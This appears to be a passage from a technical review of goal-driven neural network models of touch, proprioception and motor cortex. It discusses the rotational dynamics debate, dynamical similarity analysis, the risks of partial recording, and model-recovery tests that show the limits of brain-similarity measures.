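Some networks learned to sort the objects into 117 categories, including chairs and microwaves. A mouse doesn't need these categories, but the team argues that such varied shapes constrain a network more than a few mouse-relevant objects would. Other networks learned without labels, by contrastive learning or by reconstructing their input. Contrastive learning worked on forces when the team flipped or rotated the pattern across the whiskers or reversed it in time, but not with the usual image alterations, such as blurring and shifting colours.

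The recordings covered 999 neurons in 11 mice that used their whiskers to classify objects. The neurons were in barrel cortex, the part of somatosensory cortex (the cortex for touch and body sense) that receives whisker signals. Recurrent networks categorised objects best and generally matched the recordings best. Among the networks trained with labels, the correlation between accuracy and neural score was 0.59. But a contrastive network had the highest neural score, even though networks trained without labels were about ten times less accurate at categorising.

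Chung and colleagues report that their best networks matched the mice better than the mice matched each other and explained all the explainable variance. This evidence is much weaker than it sounds because the experiment had only six stimuli, a concave and a convex object at three distances each. These make 15 pairs, so each RSA score compares two lists of 15 numbers. When the team compared each mouse with the others pooled together, the average score was 0.175 with a standard error of 0.161, hardly distinguishable from zero. The highest score was 1.34, which is impossible for a true correlation and probably means that the noise correction was unstable. The team acknowledges that the field needs recordings with more stimuli. Until those exist, the study shows that the method can be applied to touch, but its ranking of architectures is tentative.

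### Rival tasks for the sense of limb position

Proprioception is the sense of where the limbs are and how they are moving. Its main sensors are muscle spindles, which respond to how far and how fast a muscle stretches. Their signals travel through the cuneate nucleus in the brainstem and then the thalamus to somatosensory cortex, including area 2. It is unclear what these areas compute. They might work out where the hand is, recognise a whole action, help to control the muscles, or just compress the incoming signals.

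Researchers can use goal-driven modelling to investigate this uncertainty. They turn each proposed function into a training task, train a separate copy of the same architecture on each task with the same inputs, and see which copy best predicts the neurons' responses. An older approach compares an animal with an ideal observer, a model that performs a task as well as the available information allows. Kell and McDermott suggest using trained networks instead when a task is too complicated for anyone to derive the ideal solution.

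In *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models*, Sandbrink, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) simulated a human arm tracing 20 letters at many places in space. The networks received the lengths and velocities of 25 muscles as input. The researchers trained 150 architectures both to name the letter, a test of action recognition, and to track the position of the hand. They compared the best networks with published descriptions of monkey neurons rather than using them to predict neural recordings.

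Neurons in monkey somatosensory cortex often prefer a particular direction of movement, and their preferred directions are spread fairly evenly, whereas those of muscle spindles mostly lie along one axis. Networks trained to name letters had directional units with evenly spread preferences in their middle layers, while networks trained to track the hand lost nearly all their directional units. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that proprioception may also serve to recognise actions. However, untrained networks had about as many directional units as the letter-naming ones, so training on letters had only preserved these units and spread their preferences more evenly.

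A direct test against neural recordings at first supported the same idea. In *Action recognition best explains neural activity in cuneate nucleus*, Marin Vargas, Bisi and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of networks to recognise actions, locate the hand, or remove redundancy from the muscle signals. The networks trained to recognise actions predicted the activity of cuneate neurons in macaques significantly better than those trained on the other two tasks.

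The group's larger study, *Task-driven neural network models predict neural dynamics of proprioception* (Marin Vargas, Bisi and colleagues, 2024), came to the opposite conclusion. The researchers used a simulated macaque arm with 39 muscles and trained 350 architectures on each of 16 tasks, making 5,600 networks. The recordings covered 159 neurons in the cuneate nucleus and 87 in area 2, from five monkeys. The monkeys moved a handle from a central point to a target, and on some trials the handle unexpectedly pushed the arm for 130 milliseconds. The researchers derived muscle lengths from video of the arm and fed them to the frozen networks to predict how each neuron's firing changed during a single movement.

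The tasks fell into groups according to how well the trained networks predicted the neurons, compared with untrained copies. These are the results for the monkeys' own movements:

| Training task | Compared with untrained copies |
|---|---|
| Position and velocity together | Clearly better |
| Position or velocity alone | Better |
| Reconstructing the muscle signals; finding the joint torques needed to reach a target | About the same |
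| Position, velocity and acceleration together; recognising actions; removing redundancy | Worse |

Networks trained on the position and velocity of the hand explained up to 40% more variance than a linear model given the muscle signals. The same architectures did poorly when trained directly on the recordings. Unlike in vision and hearing, the layers did not correspond to successive stages of the pathway, since deep layers best predicted both the cuneate nucleus and area 2.

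### How far to trust the winning task

This kind of comparison ranks only the tasks that researchers try, so an untested task could do better than the best of the 16. But the longer list of tasks can't fully explain why action recognition went from first place to doing worse than untrained networks. Locating the hand lost to action recognition in 2022 but beat it in the larger study. Something else must have changed the order, such as the simulated movements, the networks or the recordings. Because a ranking can depend on such details, it is weak evidence about what a brain area is for unless it holds up across several versions of the comparison.

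Networks can also match the brain poorly because they learned their task badly. Networks that also had to predict acceleration were less accurate on position and velocity, and Marin Vargas and colleagues suggest that this is why they matched the brain poorly. The torque networks learned by copying another network that controlled a simulated arm. This indirect training may have limited how well they learned, so their result is not strong evidence against a role in controlling movement.

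Networks trained to report the hand's position in space scored nearly the same as networks trained to report joint angles, so the comparison can't show which of these coordinate systems the brain uses. The monkeys' reaches covered only a small area, and larger movements might reveal a difference.

On almost all of the 16 tasks, networks that performed better also predicted the neurons better. Marin Vargas and colleagues take this as a sign that proprioception is optimised for all of these roles. A simpler explanation is that some architectures are better both at performing tasks and at predicting neurons. When the handle pushed the monkey's arm, even untrained copies of the more accurate networks predicted the neurons better.

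All of these comparisons also depend on the simulated sense organ. Sandbrink and colleagues cite recordings from human spindles whose firing approximately follows

k₁ + k₂ · length + k₃ · velocity + k₄ · acceleration + k₅ · muscle activation

where the k's are constants. Both groups of networks received only length and velocity. This is a reasonable approximation when something else moves a relaxed arm, but in voluntary movement the muscles are active and the nervous system adjusts the spindles' sensitivity. The simplified input should therefore suit the trials in which the handle pushed the arm. Yet training improved predictions for voluntary movements and gave little or no benefit for the pushes, and the difference remained when the team matched the number and length of the trials.

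Marin Vargas and colleagues propose that during voluntary movement, motor areas send a prediction of the limb's position and velocity to the cuneate nucleus and area 2. No such prediction would accompany an unexpected push to the limb. If they are right, the networks match these areas partly because they were trained to estimate something similar to this prediction. The areas would then contain an estimate of the limb's state, but they need not compute it from spindle signals as the networks do. The networks receive no signal from motor areas, so the study doesn't test this explanation directly.

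Changing the simulated sense organ is one way to check how much a network's results depend on it. In hearing, *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* trained the same architectures on simulated signals from either a normal auditory nerve or one driven by an implant, so the networks can be compared with people who have normal hearing and people who use implants. For proprioception, *Deep‐learning models of the ascending proprioceptive pathway are subject to illusions* simulated the effect of vibration on the muscles. Networks trained without vibration to estimate the body's state then made errors like the illusions that people experience. This supports the idea that the pathway estimates the state of the limbs, although any system that relies on signals from muscle spindles would probably make similar errors.

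A more complete simulation could also supply the missing muscle activation. *The embodied brain* (2026) describes a model of the mouse forelimb with 50 muscles that replays recorded movements to infer the activation of each muscle. The paper also reports that somatosensory and motor cortex carry information about posture and muscles. Training networks on the rival tasks with such inputs would show whether the position and velocity task still performs best.

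## Does the method work for motor cortex?

In the studies of vision, hearing and touch, researchers gave the network the same stimulus as the animal and compared the responses. Movement has no comparable stimulus. When a monkey reaches for a target, for example, the target stays still while activity in the monkey's motor cortex changes continuously for half a second or more. Researchers can instead measure the output and train a network to reproduce it. The output is usually the electrical activity of the arm muscles (electromyography, or EMG). Other networks produce hand velocity, as in *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control*, or commands that move a simulated arm.

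A feedforward network always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't turn a constant target into a changing pattern of muscle activity. Models of motor cortex therefore use recurrent networks, whose units feed activity back into one another.

### Networks that run through time

A recurrent network updates its activity in small steps. In the version used by Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, the rule for one layer is

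hₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) hₜ + k · tanh(W_in sₜ + W_rec hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the list of the units' activities at time t, sₜ is the input, W_in and W_rec are the weights on the input and on the connections between units, and b is a constant for each unit. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The number k is the time step divided by the units' time constant, which sets how quickly their activity fades. With a step of 10 milliseconds and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, k is 0.5, so each unit keeps half of its current activity and takes the other half from its new inputs. The output at each moment is a weighted sum of the units' activities.

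Backpropagation can still set the weights. The algorithm treats each time step as another layer, with the same weights in every layer, and carries the error back from the end of the movement to its beginning.

The comparison with the brain also changes. During a reach, the network's activity traces a trajectory through a space with one axis per unit, and the recorded neurons' activity traces one through a space with one axis per neuron. Modellers still compare two tables, as in vision, but each row is now a moment in a type of reach instead of an image.

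### Rotations in motor cortex

Most theories of motor cortex assumed that each neuron represents some property of the movement, such as the direction or speed of the hand. The recordings fit this assumption awkwardly. A neuron's firing often rises and falls several times during one reach, and the reach it prefers during preparation may not be the one it prefers during movement. In 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, tested the idea that motor cortex is instead a dynamical system, in which the current activity largely determines what happens next:

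ṙ = f(r) + u

where r is the firing rates of all the neurons, ṙ is how fast they are changing, and u is input from outside.

They recorded 469 single neurons from motor and premotor cortex in four monkeys, and a further 364 signals from electrode arrays in two of them. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a cue and then reached, in 27 to 108 different ways depending on the dataset. The team looked for structure with a method called jPCA:

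1. Average each neuron's firing over repeats of the same reach.
2. Reduce the population to the six combinations of neurons that vary most.
3. Fit the equation ẋ = Mx to these six numbers, allowing only matrices M that produce pure rotation. In two dimensions, such a matrix gives ẋ₁ = −ωx₂ and ẋ₂ = ωx₁, so the point circles the origin ω/2π times a second.
4. Plot the trajectories in the plane where the fitted rotation is strongest.

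In that plane, the trajectories began to rotate as preparation gave way to movement, and they rotated in the same direction for every reach, even for reaches that curved in opposite directions. The rotation lasted only 1 to 1.5 cycles. A single plane captured 28% of the variance in the recordings on average, and two or three such planes together captured 50 to 70%.

jPCA fits a rotation to any data it receives, so the controls are important. Churchland and colleagues found no comparable rotations in shuffled data, in simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, or in muscle activity. They could still reproduce the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, almost perfectly by adding two rotations of fixed frequency. They proposed that preparation sets the starting point and that the rotations that follow supply the components of the muscle commands.

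If muscle commands come from rotations of fixed frequency, as the proposal holds, a faster reach should need larger rotations, and the recordings showed this. The prediction was surprising because, on most theories, activity in motor cortex should unfold faster when the arm moves faster.

### A network trained to produce muscle activity

The 2012 study described a pattern but did not explain why motor cortex should have it. Three years later, Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues, in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, asked whether the pattern would arise in a network that only had to produce muscle activity. They used recordings from two monkeys making 27 different reaches, some around barriers. The networks had 300 units and learned to reproduce the activity recorded from seven or eight sites in the upper-arm and shoulder muscles.

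Each network received a "hold" signal and six constant numbers that specified the reach. When both inputs switched off, the network had to generate the muscle activity for that reach on its own.

The team trained two kinds of network. The "complicated" networks started with strong random connections, and training only reduced their error. The "regularised" networks started with weaker connections, and training minimised

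error + α · (size of the input and output weights) + β · (firing rates) + γ · (complexity of the dynamics)

The last penalty measures how strongly a small change in the units' activity spreads through the recurrent connections. If it fell to zero, any such change would fade within the units' own time constant of 50 milliseconds. The penalty therefore leaves only the recurrent interactions that the task requires.

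Both kinds of network reproduced the muscle activity equally well, but only the regularised ones resembled motor cortex. To measure the resemblance, Sussillo and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It looks for a weighted sum of neurons and a weighted sum of units whose activity over time and across reaches correlates as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Almost any two populations will share one or two patterns, such as a change when movement starts, so the informative question is how many pairs correlate well. The team first reduced each population to its ten strongest dimensions, to stop CCA from matching patterns that hardly occur in the data, and then averaged the ten correlations. These are the results for one monkey:

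| | Motor cortex | Regularised network | Complicated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in muscle activity | | 7% | 7% |
| Fit of a pure rotation (R²) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Rotation frequencies (Hz) | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Average canonical correlation with motor cortex | | 0.74 | 0.51 |

In another simulation, networks started out complicated and became simpler as the penalties took effect. The error in muscle activity fell quickly and then rose very slightly over the second half of training, while the similarity to motor cortex kept rising. Without the penalties, a fully trained network resembled the recordings only slightly more than an untrained one did, so most of the resemblance came from the pressure towards simplicity. In visual cortex, by contrast, networks that did the task better generally predicted the neurons better, at least up to a point.

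The networks were not wholly independent of the recordings, because their six constant inputs came from the monkeys' own neural activity during preparation. These inputs can't explain the main result, since an untrained network with the same inputs had an average correlation below 0.6. The recordings were also averaged and smoothed, which might favour any model with smooth activity, but models tuned to hand movement are also smooth and they too scored below 0.6. The muscle activity that the regularised network had learned to produce matched the neurons less well than the network itself did.

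Since every connection in the network is known, Sussillo and colleagues could work out how it produced the muscle activity. When the hold signal ended, the regularised network had a single fixed point, a state in which its activity would not change. For all 27 reaches, activity moved towards this point and rotated around it in the same direction, with a different size and starting phase for each reach. The complicated networks had very many approximate fixed points. They were also much more sensitive to noise in their inputs and to random changes in their connections, which suggests why a brain might favour the simpler solution.

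*Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* later applied the same approach to monkeys that pedalled at different speeds. Its networks, again trained to generate muscle activity, converged on a consistent solution with little "tangling". A trajectory is tangled when two nearly identical states lead in different directions, which makes a system vulnerable to noise. Network activity accounted for the responses of single neurons better than muscle activity did. This usefully extends the earlier work because pedalling at a chosen speed has different demands from a single brief reach.

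### From seeing an object to grasping it

Sussillo's network models motor cortex as a single population and is given its instructions as input. In 2020, Jonathan Michaels and colleagues at the German Primate Center built a network that takes an image as input instead. According to the Bernstein Network's *Ein Objekt greifen* (2020), two monkeys wearing data gloves grasped 42 objects of different shapes and sizes. A light briefly illuminated each object, and the monkey waited for a signal before grasping it, so the researchers could separate neural activity related to seeing, planning and moving.

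The network received pictures of the same objects from the monkey's viewpoint and learned to produce the muscle activity needed to grasp them. It had three connected recurrent modules, one for each area that the researchers recorded. The module that received visual information corresponded to an area of parietal cortex, the middle one to premotor cortex, and the one that drove the muscles to primary motor cortex. Training used the monkeys' behaviour but not their neural activity, and the trained network's dynamics closely resembled those of the three areas. Yamins and Nayebi count this as one of the cases where a model's parts match brain areas in anatomical order.

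The match between modules and areas is less surprising because the network's divisions were built in. A module next to the muscles will tend to have muscle-like activity, and a module next to the image will tend to distinguish objects by appearance, whatever either of them computes. A fairer test is whether each module matches its own area better than it matches the neighbouring area. *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning* made this comparison for a similar network that controlled reaching and had only a premotor and a motor module. Each module matched its own area better than the other area, although here too the designers had decided which module received the input and which produced the output.

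### What causes the rotations?

Churchland and colleagues wrote that the circuit responsible for the rotations might lie within motor cortex or might run through the spinal cord and structures beneath the cortex. Many researchers nonetheless took the rotations as evidence that connections within motor cortex generate the muscle commands, largely without input from the senses or the rest of the brain.

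Kalidindi and colleagues tested the stronger interpretation with a network that controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The network had two layers of 500 units and received joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity with a delay of 50 milliseconds. It learned either to hold the arm in place when something pushed it or to reach for a target. The team then trained new networks without any recurrent connections. They also removed the term that carries a unit's activity from one step to the next, so any change over time had to come from the inputs.

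These networks could still control the arm, and their activity still rotated. The table shows how well a pure rotation fitted each set of signals (R²).

| Signals | Resisting a push | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer, with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Output layer, without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Joint angles and velocities | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Muscle activity | 0.02 | 0.03 |

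The rotations come from the motion of the joints. When an arm moves and stops, its velocity changes before its position does, so a plot of one against the other curves round, as it does for a pendulum. A network that receives both signals can show the same rotation. When the simulated arm had to follow a target at constant speed, this relationship no longer held, and the fit for the recurrent network fell to 0.13.

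Rotations were similarly widespread in the monkeys' brains. When the monkeys' arms were pushed, the rotational fit was 0.41 for 553 neurons in motor cortex and 0.49 for 219 neurons in somatosensory and parietal cortex. Rotations also appeared in somatosensory area 2 during reaching. Because rotations appear in sensory areas, in the joints, and in networks without recurrent connections, finding them in motor cortex doesn't by itself show that motor cortex generates them.

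Sensory feedback can't be the whole cause either. Activity in motor cortex starts to change about 150 milliseconds before the hand moves, and much of the original analysis covered that period. Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't reproduce this early activity, which must come from processing inside the brain, possibly including inputs from other areas. The activity in their networks also rotated more slowly without recurrent connections. In reaching, its main frequency was 1.4 Hz, compared with 2.1 Hz in the recurrent networks.

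The strength of the rotations also depends on choices that have little to do with the brain. When the recurrent network received the position and velocity of the hand instead of joint angles, the fit in the pushing task fell from 0.55 to 0.20. Starting training from stronger random connections raised it to 0.50. A modeller who reported only one of these versions could reach quite different conclusions about feedback, depending on which version it was.

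Rotations can arise in other ways, because they require only two strong patterns of activity that are consistently about a quarter of a cycle apart. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) produced rotations in simulated neurons that only represented hand velocity, with different delays. They also devised a test that shuffles each neuron's responses between reaches while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. The rotations in the simulated velocity neurons did not depend specifically on which response belonged to which reach, and they concluded that a dynamical system explains the real recordings better. Even so, *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* criticised the rotational account in 2019, and *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics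 in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes the pattern to waves of activity spreading across the cortex.

The rotations are still informative, because many other signals lack them. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, reported that the supplementary motor area has different dynamics, although it also takes part in reaching. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, found that even primary motor cortex lacks rotations when monkeys grasp an object without reaching. A model of reaching that produces no rotations is therefore probably wrong, but producing them doesn't show that a model has the right mechanism, because several incompatible mechanisms can produce them.

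### Networks that control a body

If part of the rotational pattern comes from the arm, a model of motor cortex needs to include a simulated arm. In Sussillo's main model, the muscle activity moved nothing and the network received no feedback. The team checked that simple forms of feedback left the solution intact, but these were filtered copies of the muscle activity, which lacks the rotational pattern. Feedback from a simulated arm differs in structure from the muscle activity.

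A body also changes what the network has to learn. Kalidindi and colleagues trained their network by penalising the arm's distance from its target and, more lightly, muscle and unit activity. They never specified the correct muscle activity, so the network had to find commands that worked. When they added noise to the muscle commands, networks with continuous feedback finished with the arm closer to the target than networks that received only a brief pulse of feedback or none.

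Kalidindi's training method calculates how each muscle command changes the movement of the arm and passes the error back through the equations of the limb. An animal has no access to those equations, and reinforcement learning doesn't need them. It tries out actions and strengthens those that earn more reward. In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* (2024), Codol and colleagues trained recurrent networks to move a simulated primate arm by either reinforcement or supervised learning, then compared the networks' activity with recordings from monkeys' motor cortex. Only the networks trained by reinforcement matched both the geometry and the dynamics of the recordings, and the match depended on a realistic limb. So the way a network learns can affect its activity even when the resulting movements are alike.

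Aldarondo and colleagues extended the approach to a whole body in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train a network to make a simulated rat imitate the recorded movements of real rats. The network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in the rats' motor cortex and sensorimotor striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, better than any measured feature of the movements did. Aldarondo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both regions help compute the commands needed for a desired movement. The rats moved freely and in varied ways, so the result is not limited to a few well-practised reaches.

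Other models add more of the brain's anatomy. *Synergizing Anatomy and Function* describes a network of frontal and parietal regions whose relative sizes come from cell counts and whose connections follow measured pathways. The network learned to manipulate objects with a humanlike robotic hand. Each addition removes one possible reason for a mismatch with the brain, but it also adds assumptions that could be wrong, as with the simulated muscle sensors in studies of limb position.

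### Comparing how activity evolves

Canonical correlations compare the paths that activity takes, and the dispute over rotations concerns what pushes activity along the path. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) in 2023 to get closer to this question. It compares the rules by which two systems move from one state to the next:

1. Record the activity of both systems over time.
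2. Expand each record into a space with more dimensions, where a linear rule can approximate nonlinear behaviour.
3. For each system, fit a matrix that predicts the next state from the current one.
4. Measure how different the two matrices are, after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) writes the last step as

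d(A, B) = min over C of ‖A − C B C⁻¹‖

where A and B are the fitted matrices, C is any rotation or reflection, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose the activity of two networks travels round the same circle, once a second in one and twice a second in the other. They pass through the same set of states, so a comparison of shape alone would find no difference. With time steps of 10 milliseconds, the first turns 3.6 degrees per step and the second 7.2, which gives a distance of about 0.09. If both turned at the same speed in differently oriented planes, the distance would be zero.

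The fitted matrix describes how activity evolves but does not show what causes it to evolve that way. If a moving arm drives a network's activity in a circle, the current state will predict the next one nearly as well as if the network's own connections produced the rotation. The recurrent and non-recurrent networks of Kalidindi and colleagues could therefore look alike by this measure. Huang and Rajan's *InputDSA* (2026) addresses this problem by separating a system's intrinsic dynamics from the effects of its inputs and comparing each part on its own. To use it on the rotations, researchers would need a record of the signals that reach motor cortex from the limb and other brain areas. *Beyond DSA* (2026) returns to the mathematical idea of conjugacy, under which two systems are equivalent if a change of coordinates turns every trajectory of one into a trajectory of the other.

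### What a small sample of neurons can hide

All these methods estimate a system's dynamics from the recorded neurons. Sussillo and colleagues had recordings of 161 neurons from one monkey and 307 from the other. They checked that jPCA recovered their network's true frequencies, but they gave it the activity of all 300 units. The corresponding check for a brain would use a tiny fraction of the cells.

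Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues showed in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024) that a model fitted to recordings from only part of a circuit can get the circuit's mechanism badly wrong. They fitted models to recordings from simulated circuits whose mechanisms they knew. Two circuits both added up an input over time and remembered the total, but they used different mechanisms. One was a line attractor, in which neurons excite one another just enough to hold any level of activity steady. The other was a feedforward chain, in which activity passes from one group of neurons to the next and no group sustains its own activity.

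The team recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five hidden dimensions to each recording. Both fits were excellent, and both models were line attractors, although the chain is not one. Earlier work had treated a circuit as an approximate line attractor if its slowest pattern of activity lasted more than twice as long as the next slowest. In the model of the chain, it lasted more than 64 times as long.

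A chain of two neurons shows how the error arises. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with strength w, neither excites itself, and both receive random noise. An experimenter who records only neuron 2 sees activity that lasts longer than it would in an isolated neuron, because neuron 1 keeps exciting it. The fitted model omits neuron 1, so it reproduces the longer activity by giving neuron 2 a connection to itself. For long recordings, the formula that Qian and colleagues derive gives this spurious connection a strength of w²/(2 + w²). If w is 4, the strength is 0.89, and activity in the model's neuron 2 persists nine times as long as it would without the connection.

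Partial recording creates no false attractors when connections are symmetric, meaning that the two neurons in each pair influence each other equally, but cortical connections are not generally symmetric. In simulated nonlinear networks, partial recording could also produce false limit cycles, which are rotations that sustain themselves. This is a particular concern for motor cortex, where researchers disagree about whether the rotations sustain themselves or depend on outside input.

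Recording only a few hundred cells can distort estimates of motor cortex's dynamics. Goal-driven networks avoid part of this problem because researchers don't fit their weights to the recorded neurons, but it still affects comparisons between a network's dynamics and those estimates. Sampling the same number of units from the network would make the comparison fairer, but two different mechanisms could still produce the same distorted estimate.

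Knowing the wiring would help more. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a model given the connectome, the full map of connections between neurons, can infer the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance from a small number of recorded ones. Without the connectome, the inference fails. The number of recorded neurons needed depends on how many dimensions the activity has, not on the size of the network. No connectome exists for a monkey's motor cortex, so for now it is more practical to tell these mechanisms apart by disturbing the activity directly and seeing whether it returns to its path, as Qian and colleagues recommend.

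## Can a network score well and still compute something different?

Qian and colleagues could tell that their fitted models were wrong because they had built the circuits themselves. Researchers can use the same approach to test the measures that compare networks with visual cortex. In a model-recovery test, they record from a network whose design they know, treat the recordings as if they came from a brain, and check whether they can use the measure to identify the right design from a list of candidates. If a measure fails this test, a high score on it is poor evidence that a network works like the brain.

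### Tests with a known answer

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, began by comparing the Brain-Scores of a range of networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and transformers. The scores hardly differed in V2, V4 and IT, where the standard deviation was about 0.02. One family stood out, but only in V1, and its designers had built known properties of V1 into it. Either these designs are about equally good models of the later areas, or Brain-Score can't measure the differences between them.

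To find out which, they replaced the brain with one known network at a time as the target. The targets and the candidate models came from the same six designs: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches through fully connected layers. In all but one case, the matching candidate had the same design as the target but started training from different random weights. The team showed the networks 3,200 object images from the IT benchmark's source data, sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, and predicted their responses with ridge regression. A real experiment is much harder, because neurons are noisy, electrodes reach fewer cells, and the brain's true design is not among the candidates.

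Regression identified the right design for most layers. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong design had a higher median score than the right one. When ResNet18 stood in for the brain, the recurrent network CORnet-S sometimes predicted it best, although ResNet18 has no recurrent connections. A researcher who didn't know which network was the "brain" would have concluded that it was recurrent. Researchers have used the high neural scores of recurrent networks as part of the case for recurrence in the ventral stream.

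CKA ranked the correct design first every time, though some others scored close to it, and the margin grew when the comparison included all of the target's units. Even in early layers, the 135 images of textures and noise from Brain-Score's V1 and V2 tests separated the designs less well than photographs and rendered objects did.

In a harder version, the team left the target's true design out of the candidates and asked only whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer, using 12 candidates of one kind and 14 of the other. The two families' scores overlapped in almost every layer. With regression, they did not differ significantly in three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of a large transformer. With CKA, they did not differ significantly in one, seven and seven layers of the same networks.

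Han and colleagues also noticed that AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The comparison is rough, since electrodes often pool the spikes of several neurons, which may be easier to predict than single units. Still, it suggests that regression scores may already be near the point where they stop telling us about design. The team also cites a comparison of models of IT's responses to faces, in which the best-performing model has to line up corresponding points on different faces, an operation with no obvious counterpart in neurons.

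### Flexible fitting can favour the wrong network

These tests had no noise. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a noisy version using human judgments instead of brain recordings. In the task, a person sees three photographs of objects and picks the odd one out. About 4.5 million such judgments are available for 1,854 photographs.

To predict the judgments, the team multiplied the activity of a network's final representational layer by a fitted matrix, which can stretch, suppress or mix the units. The similarity S of two images is the inner product of their transformed activity. For images a, b and c, the probability that a person picks a is

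P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

so a is the likely choice when b and c are the most similar pair. The constant T sets how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan adjusted it to match people, who agree with the majority 67.8% of the time.

They fitted 20 vision networks to the human judgments and used each fitted network to generate a set of artificial judgments. They then tried to identify which network had produced each set by comparing how well all 20 predicted it, starting again from their original features. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

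| Artificial judgments used for fitting | Source correctly identified |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | under 20% |
| 100,000 | under 50% |
| 4.2 million | under 80% |

The errors were systematic. A ResNet-50 trained to match images with text repeatedly scored higher than the network that had generated the data. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. In a larger set of 30 networks, the test identified even the general type of training (with labels, without labels, or with text) only 73.7% of the time.

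The networks hardest to identify were those whose arrangement of images had changed most when the team fitted them to human judgments. A likely reason is that such a network has to relearn that large change from limited data, while a rival that started closer to human judgments has less to learn.

Restricting the matrix made identification more reliable but made predictions of the human judgments worse. Researchers who choose a fitting method for predictive accuracy will therefore tend to choose one that is bad at telling networks apart. With the unrestricted matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real judgments, and no single one was significantly better than the rest.

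Avitan and Golan caution that their results don't show how severe the problem is for neural recordings, which contain many continuous responses instead of a single choice. One case from mouse visual cortex suggests that the problem does arise in such recordings. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, tested a leading model of that area with moving gratings and dot patterns, as a physiologist would. The model's makers fitted it to neural responses to video, so it is not goal-driven. It predicts those responses well, but its early stages contain a large group of units that respond strongly to every pattern in every direction, and the mouse has no such group. Its middle, recurrent stage looked most like cortex. The last stage, fitted separately for each mouse, predicts accurately by combining many specialised maps in a way that Bertram and colleagues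 consider biologically implausible.

### High-dimensional layers have an advantage

A regression can use only what a layer contains, so a layer that contains more different things should have a better chance of predicting any given neuron. A common measure of this variety is effective dimensionality:

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the layer's activity along its i-th principal component. If three components have equal variance, D is 3. If their variances are 8, 1 and 1, D is about 1.5, because one component dominates.

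Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured latent dimensionality (D) in 568 layers, mostly from ResNets that were trained on different tasks or untrained. Layers with higher D predicted macaque IT better. This was also true when comparing the same layer across differently trained networks, so depth and the number of units can't explain the relationship. The relationship held within untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks separately, and when using representational similarity analysis (RSA) with no fitting. Human object-selective cortex showed the same pattern, but macaque V1 did not.

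Their simulations show why this complicates inferences about mechanism. If networks differ a lot in dimensionality and overlap with the brain at least a little, the higher-dimensional ones will generally predict it better, even if the brain's own activity is low-dimensional. But high dimensionality may also be useful to an animal. In the same study, high-dimensional layers were better for learning 50 new object categories from 50 images each. Their advantage in predicting the brain could therefore reflect a real property of good visual systems as well as a bias in the measure.

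Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, separated dimensionality from a match in content by means of a formula for the error of ridge regression. The variance of the neurons' responses is divided among the layer's principal components, and Wᵢ is the share that lies along component i. After a fit to p images, the expected error, as a fraction of the total variance, is

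E(p) = Σᵢ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p), where Eᵢ(p) = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

The numbers κ and γ depend on p, the ridge penalty α and all the λs:

κ = α + κ Σᵢ λᵢ/(pλᵢ + κ) and γ = Σᵢ pλᵢ²/(pλᵢ + κ)²

κ acts as a soft threshold. If pλᵢ is nine times κ, the error on that component is 1% of what it would be if λᵢ were zero. If pλᵢ is a tenth of κ, the error is still 83% of that value. The regression therefore learns strong components quickly and weak ones hardly at all. The λs determine how many components it can learn, and the Ws determine whether learning them helps predict the responses of these neurons.

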